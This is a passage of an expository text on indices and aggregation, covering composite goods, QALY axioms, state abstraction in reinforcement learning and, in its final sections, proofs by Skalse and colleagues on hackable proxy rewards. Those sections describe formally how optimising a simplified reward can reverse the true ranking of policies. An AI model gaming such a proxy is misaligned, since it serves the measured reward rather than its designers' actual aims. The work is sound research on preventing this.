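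The scores in an additive formula are fixed up to a common change of unit and a shift in each zero point, so they form an interval scale. But this scale comes from trade-offs between sure bundles and may not be right for gambles. Taking logarithms to turn a product into a sum keeps the order of sure bundles but can reverse the order of gambles, as relabelling the pupil's marks did.

### Hicks's composite good

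Lumping goods together can also be safe regardless of preferences, if the goods are sold only in fixed proportions. Suppose the café sells hot drinks only as a set tray of two coffees and one tea. The number of trays is then a perfect index of hot drinks, however much sugar the customer has, because the bundles that caused the reversal are no longer for sale.

Hicks also showed, in *Value and Capital*, that we can treat a collection of goods as one commodity as long as their relative prices do not change. He compares such a collection to potatoes, which a cook may roast or boil. We can still speak of a person's demand for potatoes, since the cook will divide them in the best way available. Likewise, we can treat money for "other goods" as one commodity when the prices of those goods stay fixed.

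In the café, suppose coffee and tea cost £1 each. With £6 for hot drinks and 2 sugars, the customer buys six coffees and gets a value of 12. With £6 and no sugar, the customer buys six teas and gets a value of 6. More money for hot drinks gives a higher value in both cases, so spending is a valid index of hot drinks even though coffee and tea are not separable from sugar. If both prices double, we can halve the spending figure and still use it as the index.

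Now suppose that only the price of coffee rises, to £3. With 2 sugars, the best use of £8 is eight teas, for a value of 8. The customer spends more than before but is worse off, so comparing spending ranks the two days in the wrong order.

Relative prices change more often than one might expect. Minagawa and Upmann (2016), in *Price Effects on Compound Commodities*, study a group of similar goods, such as brands of a spirit, whose prices include a fixed cost per bottle. If two brands cost £4 and £1 before a fixed cost of £1, their shelf prices are £5 and £2. Doubling the part that depends on the brand raises these to £9 and £3, so the expensive brand goes from 2.5 to 3 times the price of the cheap one. A buyer who gives up one expensive bottle then wants more than one cheap bottle in return. If we ignore the effect of the tax making buyers poorer, a tax proportional to price can increase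 the number of bottles sold, as long as the spirits and other goods are not, on average, substitutes. A government that treated spirits as a single good would expect the tax to reduce that number.

Lewbel (1996), in *Aggregation without Separability*, relaxes Hicks's condition. Relative prices within the group may vary, provided the variation behaves like well-behaved random errors. This is more plausible for real prices, but it is still an assumption about the conditions people face and can fail if those conditions change.

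### Quality-adjusted life years

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is an index of two goods, length of life and quality of health. Health services use it to compare treatments that otherwise have little in common. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give the example of treating hepatitis and vaccinating against measles. The formula is

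QALYs = the sum, over all health states, of (years in the state) × (weight of the state).

Full health has weight 1 and being dead has weight 0. A state that people consider worse than being dead has a negative weight. Ten years at weight 0.7 count as 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health.

Researchers get the weights by asking people to make trade-offs. In a *time trade-off*, people judge how many healthy years would be as good as, say, ten years in the state. In a *standard gamble*, they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

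For someone who stays in one state until death, the formula reduces to U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T, where Q is the health state, V(Q) its weight and T the number of years. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked out when a person's own preferences take a form like this. Later authors usually cite three conditions from their work:

- *Mutual utility independence*: the ranking of gambles on health does not depend on length of life, and the ranking of gambles on length does not depend on health. This is separability extended to gambles.
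- *Constant proportional trade-offs*: a person who would give up 3 of 10 years for a cure would also give up 6 of 20.
- *Risk neutrality*: in a given state of health, a person is indifferent between a gamble on years of life and its average for certain.

*Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) shows that fewer conditions are enough. For a person who maximises expected value, the formula holds exactly when the person is risk neutral over years of life in every health state and regards all states as equivalent if they last zero years. In the proof, risk neutrality makes value linear in years for each state, so U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T. At zero years only C(Q) is left, and since all states are then equivalent, C is the same for every state. Subtracting this constant doesn't change the ranking and leaves V(Q) × T.

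Without the condition about zero years, the lines can cross. If T years are worth 2 + T in one state and 1.5T in another, the first state is better for lives shorter than four years and the second for longer ones, so no fixed weights could rank them for every length of life. But it is hard to see why anyone would reject the condition, since someone who lives for no time has no state of health to care about. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, point out that multiplication by zero works the same way, since the product is zero whatever the other number is.

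Negative weights are harder to handle. People want more years in good health but fewer in a state worse than death, so the ranking of lengths depends on the state, and length is no longer separable from health. Bleichrodt (1995) noted that such states violate the independence condition. The product formula can still describe them, because a negative weight reverses the order of the years.

### Ten years or a gamble

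Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that critics of the QALY as a measure of individual preferences should focus on its assumption of risk neutrality. Suppose a patient can choose between ten healthy years for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 22 healthy years and immediate death. The gamble is worth ½ × 22 + ½ × 0 = 11 QALYs, so the index ranks it above the certain ten years.

A cautious patient may well prefer the certain option. If the patient values T healthy years at √T, the certain option is worth 3.16 and the gamble is worth ½ × √22 = 2.35, the same as 5.5 healthy years for certain. A doctor who chooses the gamble for its higher expected QALY count therefore leaves the patient worse off by the equivalent of 4.5 healthy years. This patient would take the gamble only if the long life exceeded 40 years, whereas the gamble has the higher expected QALY count once the long life exceeds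 20.

One repair is to discount later years. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that their theorem still holds if T stands for discounted years, and a person who is risk-neutral over discounted years is risk-averse over ordinary ones. At 3% a year, with the first year counted in full, the ten years are worth 8.8 discounted years and the gamble 8.2, so the ranking matches the patient's. If the long life is 35 years instead of 22, the gamble is worth 11.1 and the ranking is again the reverse of the patient's. Turner and colleagues describe a more general repair, a risk-adjusted QALY that includes people's attitudes to risk and has the ordinary QALY as a special case.

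### Tests on people

*The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles* (Tsuchiya and Dolan, 2005) reviewed 20 studies that tested whether people's preferences meet the conditions. Many had fewer than 100 participants, often students or patients, and the review did not grade the studies' quality.

Most individuals violate constant proportional trade-offs, but group averages often satisfy them. In interviews with over 500 gallstone patients, the average trade-offs for states lasting 12 months and 12 years did not differ significantly. Other studies found that people give up a smaller share of their time when the time is short. About a quarter of 64 hospital inpatients would give up no time for better health when they had less than a year to live, but would give up some when they had longer.

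Some health states also seem to become unbearable after a while. Of 86 students, 58% preferred living 25 years with metastasised breast cancer to living 50 years with it. Yet most of those students also judged the 50 years equivalent to more healthy years than the 25. They may have doubled their answer when the number in the question doubled, in which case time trade-offs are too easy a test of proportionality.

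When health changes over time, the QALY formula also requires that the value of a state not depend on what comes before or after it. Richardson and colleagues asked 63 women to value a sequence of worsening breast cancer states, first as separate states and then as a whole. Adding up the separate values gave 30–50% more QALYs than valuing the whole, perhaps because the women dreaded what was coming. The evidence is better for a weaker condition, that changing a stretch shared by two health histories does not change which one a person prefers. This held in 36 of 42 tests with Treadwell's 163 psychology students.

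A person can pass one of these tests without having preferences that fit the QALY. The cautious patient above could value T years in state Q at V(Q) × √T, which satisfies both constant proportional trade-offs and mutual utility independence, but the QALY would still misrank the gamble. Each condition follows from the QALY formula, however, so a person who really violates one cannot have preferences that fit the formula.

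Mehrez and Gafni (1989), in *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, warned that using QALYs may lead to choosing an option the patient does not prefer. They proposed asking people how many healthy years would be as good as a whole health history. This avoids assuming that the value of a history is the sum of the values of its parts. But there are infinitely many possible histories, and Tsuchiya and Dolan think valuing them all is virtually impossible.

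### Whether a public measure must match each person's preferences

Defenders of the QALY argue that it can fit public decisions, which affect many patients at once, without fitting every individual. One version of this defence relies on averages. Tsuchiya and Dolan note that policymakers use mean or median valuations, which fit the conditions much better than individual ones do. Many individual violations go in no consistent direction, so they partly cancel out and may be mostly noise.

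This works less well for risk. Turner and colleagues report that studies of gambles on survival consistently find departures from risk neutrality, and Bleichrodt and colleagues describe the general finding as caution. Because the errors mostly go in one direction, they don't cancel out.

A bolder version uses health, rather than preference satisfaction, as the fine measure. This is the extra-welfarist view, on which a health service aims at health itself and how well it satisfies preferences is a separate matter. If 1,000 patients face the choice between ten years and the gamble, the certain treatment yields 10,000 healthy years and the gamble yields about 11,000. If their outcomes are independent, the total will vary by only a few per cent, so the service has little reason to be cautious on its own account. But about 500 patients would die at once under the gamble, and if all 1,000 are as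 cautious as the patient above, every one of them would have refused it. The extra-welfarist can consistently accept this, but it is a serious drawback, and the theorems about individual preferences no longer support the measure.

Adding QALYs across people also requires separability between persons. *Productivity and quality-adjusted life years* (2024) states this as an axiom: if two distributions of health differ only for some people, the comparison between them should depend only on those people. Someone who cares about a patient's position relative to others could reasonably reject this axiom. The usual sum also counts every QALY equally, whoever receives it, and the public does not seem to agree. Dolan, Shaw and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how people value health gains across society in *QALY maximisation and people's preferences*, and judged the rule of maximising total QALYs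 to be descriptively flawed.

A measure that adds up over people can still reflect some concern for equality. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) characterises a family of measures that raise each person's lifetime to a power, much like the square root for the cautious patient. When the power is below one, an extra year counts for more if it goes to someone whose life would otherwise be short.

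## Proofs from reinforcement learning: merging states and keeping the best policy

Planning problems grow quickly as they become more realistic. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) describes an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. On a 3 × 3 grid the problem has 93 states. On a 100 × 100 grid it has about ten million, because every combination of position, battery level and passenger status is a separate state. Programmers therefore merge states that seem alike and plan with the smaller set. Whether the resulting plan works well in the original problem depends on what the merged states have in common.

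### State abstraction

A *state abstraction* is a map φ that assigns every state s to a class φ(s). To plan with classes, we also need to know what each action pays in a class and where it leads. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define both as weighted averages. Each state s in a class C gets a weight ω(s), and the weights within a class add up to 1. Then

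reward for action a in C = Σ ω(s) × R(s, a)

probability that a leads from C to class D = Σ ω(s) × P(D | s, a),

where the sums run over the states in C. The result is a *merged model*. A policy for this model chooses an action for each class, and the agent carries it out in the original problem by looking up the class of its current state.

A merged model can therefore express only policies that act the same way in states that were merged together. It leaves out all other policies, whereas a pass mark gives every plan a score.

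Merging also discards information about the past. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which the result of an action taken in a class of merged states depends on what the agent did before entering the class, because the earlier action determined which of those states it is in. No merged model can represent this dependence, and each choice of weights gives a different approximation.

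### Five levels of merging

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five levels of abstraction by what merged states must share. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the consequences for two kinds of agent. A planner knows the merged model and calculates its best policy. A learner has only experience, and uses *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of each action's value in each class. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

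reward received + γ × highest estimate in the next class.

The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy. Its optimal value is the expected return if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

| Merged states share | Planning keeps | Q-learning finds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | The value of every policy the merged model can express | A best policy |
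| The value of every action under each of those policies | The value of every policy the merged model can express | A best policy |
| The optimal value of every action | The best policy and the optimal values | A best policy |
| A best action and its value | The best policy and its value | A best policy, though some estimates may never settle |
| A best action | Sometimes not even the best policy | Sometimes a worse policy |

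*Bisimulation* is the strictest level. Under the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), merged states s and s′ must have the same reward for every action a, R(s, a) = R(s′, a), and the same probability of leading to each class C of merged states, P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a). They may lead to different states as long as those states are merged with each other.

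In one of Abel and colleagues' test problems, an agent moves up, left or right on a grid ten cells high and four wide, and earns a reward only at the top. Cells in the same row have the same rewards and lead to the same rows, so the 40 cells merge into ten classes. A grid of the same height but a million cells wide would also merge into ten. The weights used to average the cells in a class make no difference, because the numbers being averaged are identical. The merged model therefore gives the true value of every policy it can express, so the two measures are equivalent for those policies.

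States can have equal values without being bisimilar. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that differences in immediate reward and differences in what follows can cancel out. For example, one state might give a reward of 1 and end the task, while another gives no reward but leads to a third state that gives a reward of 1. If the agent has no choices to make and we ignore discounting, the first two states both have value 1. Merging them with equal weights produces a class that gives an average reward of ½ and leads to the third state half the time, so its value is also ½ + ½ × 1 = 1.

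If merged states share only the optimal value of each action, averaging them still preserves those values, so the best policy remains the best. The values of worse policies may change.

Merging states that share a best action and its value can combine more states, because the values of the other actions can differ. It still preserves the best policy, since no other action beats the best one in any of the merged states, and so none can beat it on average. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which the agent can also change a colour and a counter, neither of which helps it reach the goal. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. States with different colours must therefore stay separate when merging by the optimal value of every action, but can be merged by position alone when only the best action and its value have to match.

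At this level, a learner's estimates for poor actions may never settle. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning on merged states converges to the solution of a merged model built from long-run probabilities and payoffs. Those probabilities and payoffs depend on how often the agent visits each merged state, which can keep changing as the agent learns. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates converge if the agent's behaviour stays fixed, and that the action with the highest estimate is optimal even if the behaviour changes.

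Merging states that share a best action can still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose action L leads to state x, while action R leads to state y and gives an immediate reward of 1. In the next step, a good action gives a reward of 10 in x and 2 in y, and a bad action gives 0 in both. The good action is best in both states. If we therefore merge them with equal weights, its average reward is 6, so L appears to be worth 6 and R appears to be worth 7. A planner using the merged model chooses R and gets 3 instead of the 10 it would get from L, and Q-learning makes the same mistake. Changing the weights does not help, because L and R lead to the same merged state, so R always appears better by 1.

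The merged model can still represent the best policy here, which is to choose L and then the good action. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which looks for a good policy directly, may still work at this level.

### Keeping the best policy but not the ranking

Merging states by their optimal action values can reverse the ranking of policies other than the best. For example, an agent might choose L to reach s₁ or R to reach s₂. It then moves automatically from s₁ to x, or from s₂ to y. In x and y, a good action gives a reward of 1, while a bad action gives 0 in x and −10 in y. All other rewards are 0, and we ignore discounting.

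Both s₁ and s₂ have an optimal value of 1, because the agent can take the good action in the next state. Each has only one action, so they meet the condition for merging by optimal action values. If we merge them with equal weights, L and R both lead to a class from which the agent reaches x or y with equal probability.

| Policy | True value | Value in the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| L or R, good in both | 1 | 1 |
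| L, good in x, bad in y | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−10) = −4.5 |
| L, bad in both | 0 | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5 |
| R, good in x, bad in y | −10 | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−10) = −4.5 |

The best policy stays best, but "R, good in x, bad in y" now ranks above "L, bad in both", although its true value is 10 lower. The R policy also ties with "L, good in x, bad in y", which is actually optimal because it never reaches y.

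The reversal also occurs with unequal weights. If s₁ has weight w, then in the merged model "R, good in x, bad in y" has value w − 10(1 − w) and "L, bad in both" has value −10(1 − w). The policy that starts with R therefore ranks higher for every w above zero.

This does not matter to someone who only wants the best policy. But someone using the merged model to choose between two flawed, already trained systems could pick the one with value −10 over the one with value 0. Merging s₁ with s₂ is justified only if the agent acts well later, and neither of these policies does. Bisimulation would keep s₁ and s₂ separate because they lead to x and y, where the bad action gives different rewards.

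Savage's small worlds had the same problem, because the average value within a class depended on the plan. Here, a policy that chooses L is always in s₁ and one that chooses R is always in s₂. Weighting the states by each policy's visits would give the correct values, but no single set of weights can match both policies. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights states by how often a chosen policy visits them. This produces much smaller merged models, but they depend on that policy. In one example, the chosen policy always moves right along a chain, so the states near the reward get no weight and the merged model contains no reward.

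A merged model can also use ranges instead of averages. Schmidt and colleagues compare weighted averages with other methods, including one that gives each transition probability a range that covers every value found within the class. In the L/R example, such a model would give "R, good in x, bad in y" a value between −10 and 1, and "L, bad in both" a value between −10 and 0. These ranges include the true values, but they overlap, so they don't determine which of the two policies is better. Taking the good action in both states is worth exactly 1 whatever the probabilities are, which is the most any policy can be worth.

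A designer may not need to value every policy correctly. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) contrasts bisimulation with the *value equivalence principle*, under which a learned model only has to get one step of the value calculation right, and only for a chosen set of policies and value functions. The choice of policies also matters when a world model's errors don't come from merging states, because those errors can reverse policy rankings too.

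### Homomorphisms and value-preserving aggregation

Bisimulation compares actions by name. Suppose one corridor has its exit on the left and another has its exit on the right. The action "left" takes a robot out of the first corridor but into a dead end in the second, so bisimulation can't merge the two corridors.

An *MDP homomorphism* can merge the two corridors because it lets us rename actions. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a problem with states, actions and rewards.) *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a pair of maps, one for states and one for the actions in each state, that preserve rewards and the probabilities of moving between classes. We can rename the correct move in both corridors "towards the exit" and then merge them. The robot still has to know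 which corridor it is in to carry out the resulting policy.

Zhao and colleagues also give a weaker condition that preserves the value of every policy. As before, the states in each class have weights, and the merged reward must be the weighted average of the true rewards. In addition, if an agent starts out spread over a class according to the class's weights and takes one step under any policy, it must then be spread over each class it could have entered according to that class's weights. The same then holds after any number of steps, so the merged value of each policy is the weighted average of its true values. If the starting states are also spread according to the weights, merging does not change any policy's expected return, and the best policy stays best.

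The L/R example fails this condition at the first step, because L leads to s₁ for certain, while the merged model assigns equal probability to s₁ and s₂. Suppose both L and R led to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The two states still wouldn't be bisimilar, but the merged model would give every policy its true value, such as −4.5 for "good in x, bad in y". As with Savage's winning number drawn from a drum, the hidden detail causes no error if chance settles it independently of what the agent chooses.

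*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) gives another case in which merging works without a homomorphism. An agent passes through s₀ and s₁, which give no reward, to reach s₂, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Since s₀ is two steps from the reward and s₁ is one, no homomorphism can merge them. But an agent that enters the merged class at s₀ always takes two steps to cross it. A merged model can represent this delay correctly by describing the whole crossing instead of each step.

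### How much approximate merging can cost

Exact conditions often save nothing. In one of Abel and colleagues' test problems, with 100 states and random transitions, no two states had identical optimal action values. They therefore studied merging states whose optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following the merged model's best policy in the original problem loses at most

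2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, and we can think of it as the number of steps that matter, or the *horizon*. It is also the highest possible return.

The horizon enters the bound twice. Suppose γ is 0.95, which makes the horizon 20, and ε is 0.01.

1. Averaging within a class can misstate an action's value by ε. The values of later classes contain similar errors, discounted by γ at each step, so the total error can reach ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2.
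2. The merged model may overrate one action by 0.2 and underrate the best one by 0.2. The planner may then choose an action worth up to 0.4 less than the best, just as a commuter who misjudged each class by d could lose 2d.
3. The planner can make this mistake at every step. The discounted losses add up to at most 0.4/(1 − γ) = 8.

The loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most 8 out of a possible 20. If γ were 0.99, the same ε would give a bound of 200, which is uninformative because the highest possible return is 100. In general, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.025 when γ is 0.95.

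Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues also set γ to 0.95 in their experiments, and in a simple taxi problem, merging some states with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 caused no loss, although the bound allows a loss of at least 16. Above 0.025, performance fell sharply. They attribute this to the taxi problem having a single goal, since an agent that loses the information it needs to reach the goal receives no reward. In the random problem, which has many near-optimal policies, performance declined smoothly.

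We can remove one of the horizon factors by picking one state from each class and using its best action throughout the class. In any other state of the class, that action is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, because the two states' values differ by at most ε for each of the two actions. Adding up these losses gives 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.4 in the example above instead of 8. The extra factor in Abel and colleagues' bound therefore comes from planning with averaged values, not from using one action per class. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) gives the same smaller bound for states within ε of each other in *bisimulation distance*. This distance measures how far two states are from being bisimilar and is never less than the difference in their optimal values.

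The drawback of merging by optimal values is that we usually have to solve the original problem to find them, as Abel and colleagues did in their experiments. Merging states with similar rewards and transitions avoids this, but their guarantee for it is far weaker. With n states, the bound is

(2ε + 2γε(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³.

For 100 states and γ = 0.95, it is empty unless ε is below about 0.000013.

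Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, give a bound that does not grow with the number of states. For tasks that last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the merged and true values of any policy that treats merged states alike differ by at most

H × η_R + ½ × H² × η_P.

Here η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states. To find η_P, we add up the differences in two merged states' probabilities of leading to each class, and take the largest total. The transition term grows with H² because a wrong transition can affect every later reward. If H is 20 and η_R and η_P are both 0.01, the bound is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 out of a possible 20.

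This bound applies to every policy that the merged model can express, so it can also guarantee their ranking. By the argument used for the commuter, two policies keep their order if their true values differ by more than 4.4, which is twice the bound. The bound guarantees nothing about ranking in the L/R example, where s₁ and s₂ lead to entirely different classes. There η_P has its maximum value of 2, which makes the bound 9, while rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 3 over the task's three steps.

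Kandemir and Çelikok also prove that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In the worst case, an agent that acts through merged states incurs a loss of this order in every episode, however much experience it has.

### When merged states need different actions

Merging two states can lower the best expected reward even if the states have equal optimal values. If the robot gets 1 for leaving its corridor and 0 for entering the dead end, its optimal value is 1 in both corridors. But if it cannot tell the corridors apart and is equally likely to be in either, its expected reward is ½ whether it goes left or right.

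Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, separate this cost from the cost of giving a whole class one value. They show that the merged model's optimal values differ from the true ones by at most

(2ε + δ) / (1 − γ).

Here ε is half the largest spread of optimal values within any class, which is the smallest error possible with one value per class. The term δ measures what the agent loses by choosing one action for the whole class instead of the best action for each state. In the corridor example, ε is zero, so the whole gap comes from δ.

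An algorithm can detect this problem by comparing the values of actions, but not by comparing the values of states. Guan and colleagues therefore designed one that uses estimated action values to decide which classes to split and which to merge. In their grid-world example, one large class forces the agent to choose among actions at random, so it may stall. Splitting the class lets the agent choose a suitable action in each part.

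An agent that chooses its own classes may never discover that they are too coarse. Kandemir and Çelikok study an agent that judges each candidate abstraction by how well the abstraction predicts its own class labels. An abstraction can do well on this test while merging states that need different actions. For example, an agent that puts every state in one class always predicts the next class correctly. The data it collects never lower the abstraction's score, and its losses continue at the same rate. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent can avoid this if one of the candidates is correct and the agent judges them all by how well they predict the value of its actions.

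## Proofs about reward functions: when a simpler reward keeps the order of policies

A designer can also leave the states of a problem alone and simplify only the reward. The agent still sees every detail of its situation, but the reward ignores some of them. Skalse and colleagues, who gave the definition of a simplification used so far, studied when an agent can safely optimise such a reward in place of the true one. They found that this depends heavily on which policies the agent can choose.

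They call two rewards *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains a reversal. Equivalent rewards avoid this, and so do *trivial* ones, which give every policy the same value. A designer would like something in between, a reward that is coarser than the true one but still gives some guidance.

### The cleaning robot

A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, who tells the robot to clean as many rooms as it can. The table also shows what happens if the kitchen is worth 3.

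| Rooms cleaned | True value, kitchen worth 2 | True value, kitchen worth 3 | Number of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| All | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, counting rooms reverses none of the true rankings. The true values all differ, and the count only turns some of those differences into ties, so it is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, the count ranks "attic and bedroom" above "kitchen", although the kitchen alone is worth more. This reversal occurs whenever the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined worth of the other two rooms. At exactly 2.5 there is no reversal, but the count breaks a true tie, so it is not a simplification.

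Another way to shorten a reward is to leave rooms out. Suppose each of the three rooms is worth 1, and the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom. A policy that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms and misses at most the kitchen, so its true reward is at least as high and there is no reversal. But the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, though the two are equally good, so again it is not a simplification. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is a reversal.

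Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that details can be left out if together they matter less than any of the details that stay in. This is not quite enough when applied room by room. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The attic matters least, but leaving it out puts "kitchen" (truly worth 2) above "attic and bedroom" (truly worth 2.5). To preserve the order, the attic would have to be worth no more than 0.5, the difference in reward between the other two rooms. In general, the omitted details together must be worth no more than the smallest gap between policies to which the proxy gives different values.

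Summing the rewards for each room also limits which ties a designer can create. Suppose the owner doesn't mind a dirty attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. To make "all" tie with "bedroom and kitchen", the attic's reward must be 0, but then cleaning the attic adds nothing even when the other rooms are dirty.

Two rewards can also each have no reversals with a third and still reverse each other. If one owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2 and another values them at 2, 1.5 and 1, both could use the room count without any reversal, but they would disagree about whether to clean the attic or the kitchen.

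### Visit counts

The value of a cleaning policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by 1 if the robot cleans the room and by 0 if it doesn't. In longer tasks, *visit counts* take the place of these ones and zeros. The visit count of an action in a state is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, with later steps discounted by γ as usual. Then

value of a policy = Σ R(s, a) × (visit count of a in s),

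where the sum runs over all states and actions.

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and chooses at each step which of the two to be in next. We can call the states "left" and "right". With γ = ½, the four deterministic policies have these visit counts:

| Policy | Left, choose left | Left, choose right | Right, choose left | Right, choose right |
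|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

For instance, if an agent always chooses left and starts on the left, it stays there, so its count is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If it starts on the right, it takes one step to get to the left, so its count is ½ + ¼ + … = 1. The average is 1.5.

An agent could also toss a coin once, at the start, to decide between "always left" and "always right". Its visit counts are then halfway between theirs, at 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Tossing a coin at every step is a different policy, with all four counts equal to 0.5. However, an agent with no memory of earlier tosses can match the counts from the single toss by staying where it is with probability ¾ at each step. In general, the visit counts of any mixture of policies can be matched without memory. *Goodhart's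 Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the visit counts of all policies as a solid shape without dents or holes, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. For any given reward, moving a fixed distance in a fixed direction within this shape changes the value by the same amount wherever we start.

### Why random policies leave no room for simplification

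The constant slope leads to the main negative result of Skalse and colleagues, their Theorem 1. If the agent can choose any stochastic policy, and two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then either one of the rewards is trivial or they are equivalent. A coarser reward that isn't trivial therefore always reverses the order of some pair. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, but nothing else about how the environment works.

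The cleaning robot shows how a good simplification breaks. Let the rooms be worth 1, 1.5 and 2, so that counting rooms makes no reversal among the eight deterministic policies. Now compare two further plans:

- Clean the attic for certain: true value 1, expected count 1.
- Clean the kitchen with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing: true value 1.8, expected count 0.9.

The count ranks the attic first, although the kitchen plan is worth 0.8 more. The reversal occurs for every kitchen probability between ½ and 1, and it has the same cause as the reversals among lotteries in decision theory. It can occur even if the robot doesn't choose at random. If the battery lasts for only one room and the kitchen door is locked one day in ten, going to the kitchen has the same probabilities as the kitchen plan.

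The proof of the theorem starts with a policy that gives every action some probability. We can nudge this policy in any direction, so the visit counts of nearby policies fill a small ball around its own. The policies in the ball that tie with it on the true reward form a flat slice through the centre, and so do those that tie with it on the proxy. If the two slices differ, they cross, and some policies between them have a higher true value than the central policy but a lower proxy value, which is a reversal. If there are no reversals, the slices must therefore be the same, and both rewards must increase on the same side of that slice. Because both values are linear in the visit counts, the two rewards then rank all policies identically, including those outside the ball.

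For the robot, the probabilities of cleaning each room can serve as visit counts. If every room starts at ½, raising the attic's probability by 0.3 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the expected number of rooms cleaned by 0.1 but changes the true value by 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1. No change in the probabilities can raise the proxy value and lower the true value if the proxy rewards are in the same proportions as the true ones, such as 2, 3 and 4.

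A blog post by Skalse, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives an easier argument that applies to agents that can remember an initial coin toss. If two non-trivial rewards make no reversal, some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. Following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise produces every value from the lowest to the highest as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture on the true reward and one on the proxy. If these two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which is a reversal.

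The "Kitchen" policy has 2/4.5 = 44% of the highest true value but only a third of the highest count. Now take a mixture that cleans everything with probability 0.39, halfway between those two fractions, and otherwise does nothing. Its true value is 1.75, which is less than the kitchen policy's 2, but its expected count is 1.17, which is more than the kitchen policy's 1. To avoid such a reversal, both rewards must place every policy at the same fraction of the way from the lowest value to the highest.

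### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. A robot that does nothing 61% of the time would probably not be deployed, a good training method should find policies that score nearly as well as possible, and many trained agents act almost deterministically. The proof needs only a small ball of policies. Such a ball fits inside the set of policies that score within any ε > 0 of the best, and inside the set of policies that take one action in each state with probability at least δ, for any δ < 1. Skalse's post extends the result to policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy.

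Suppose one robot cleans every room except that it skips the attic 3% of the time, and another does the same but skips the kitchen 2% of the time. The first has an expected count of 2.97 and a true value of 4.47, and the second has an expected count of 2.98 and a true value of 4.46. The count therefore ranks the second robot higher although the first is better, even though both are nearly optimal and nearly deterministic.

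But the difference in true value is only 0.01. Any policy whose expected count is within ε of 3 loses at most 2ε of true value, because the worst it can do is skip the kitchen with probability ε. The theorem shows that restricting the policies can't remove every reversal, but the remaining ones may be small. Here they shrink with ε because cleaning everything is the best policy under both rewards. If the two rewards had different best policies, looking only at policies with a high proxy value would not make the loss small.

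### What equivalent rewards can look like

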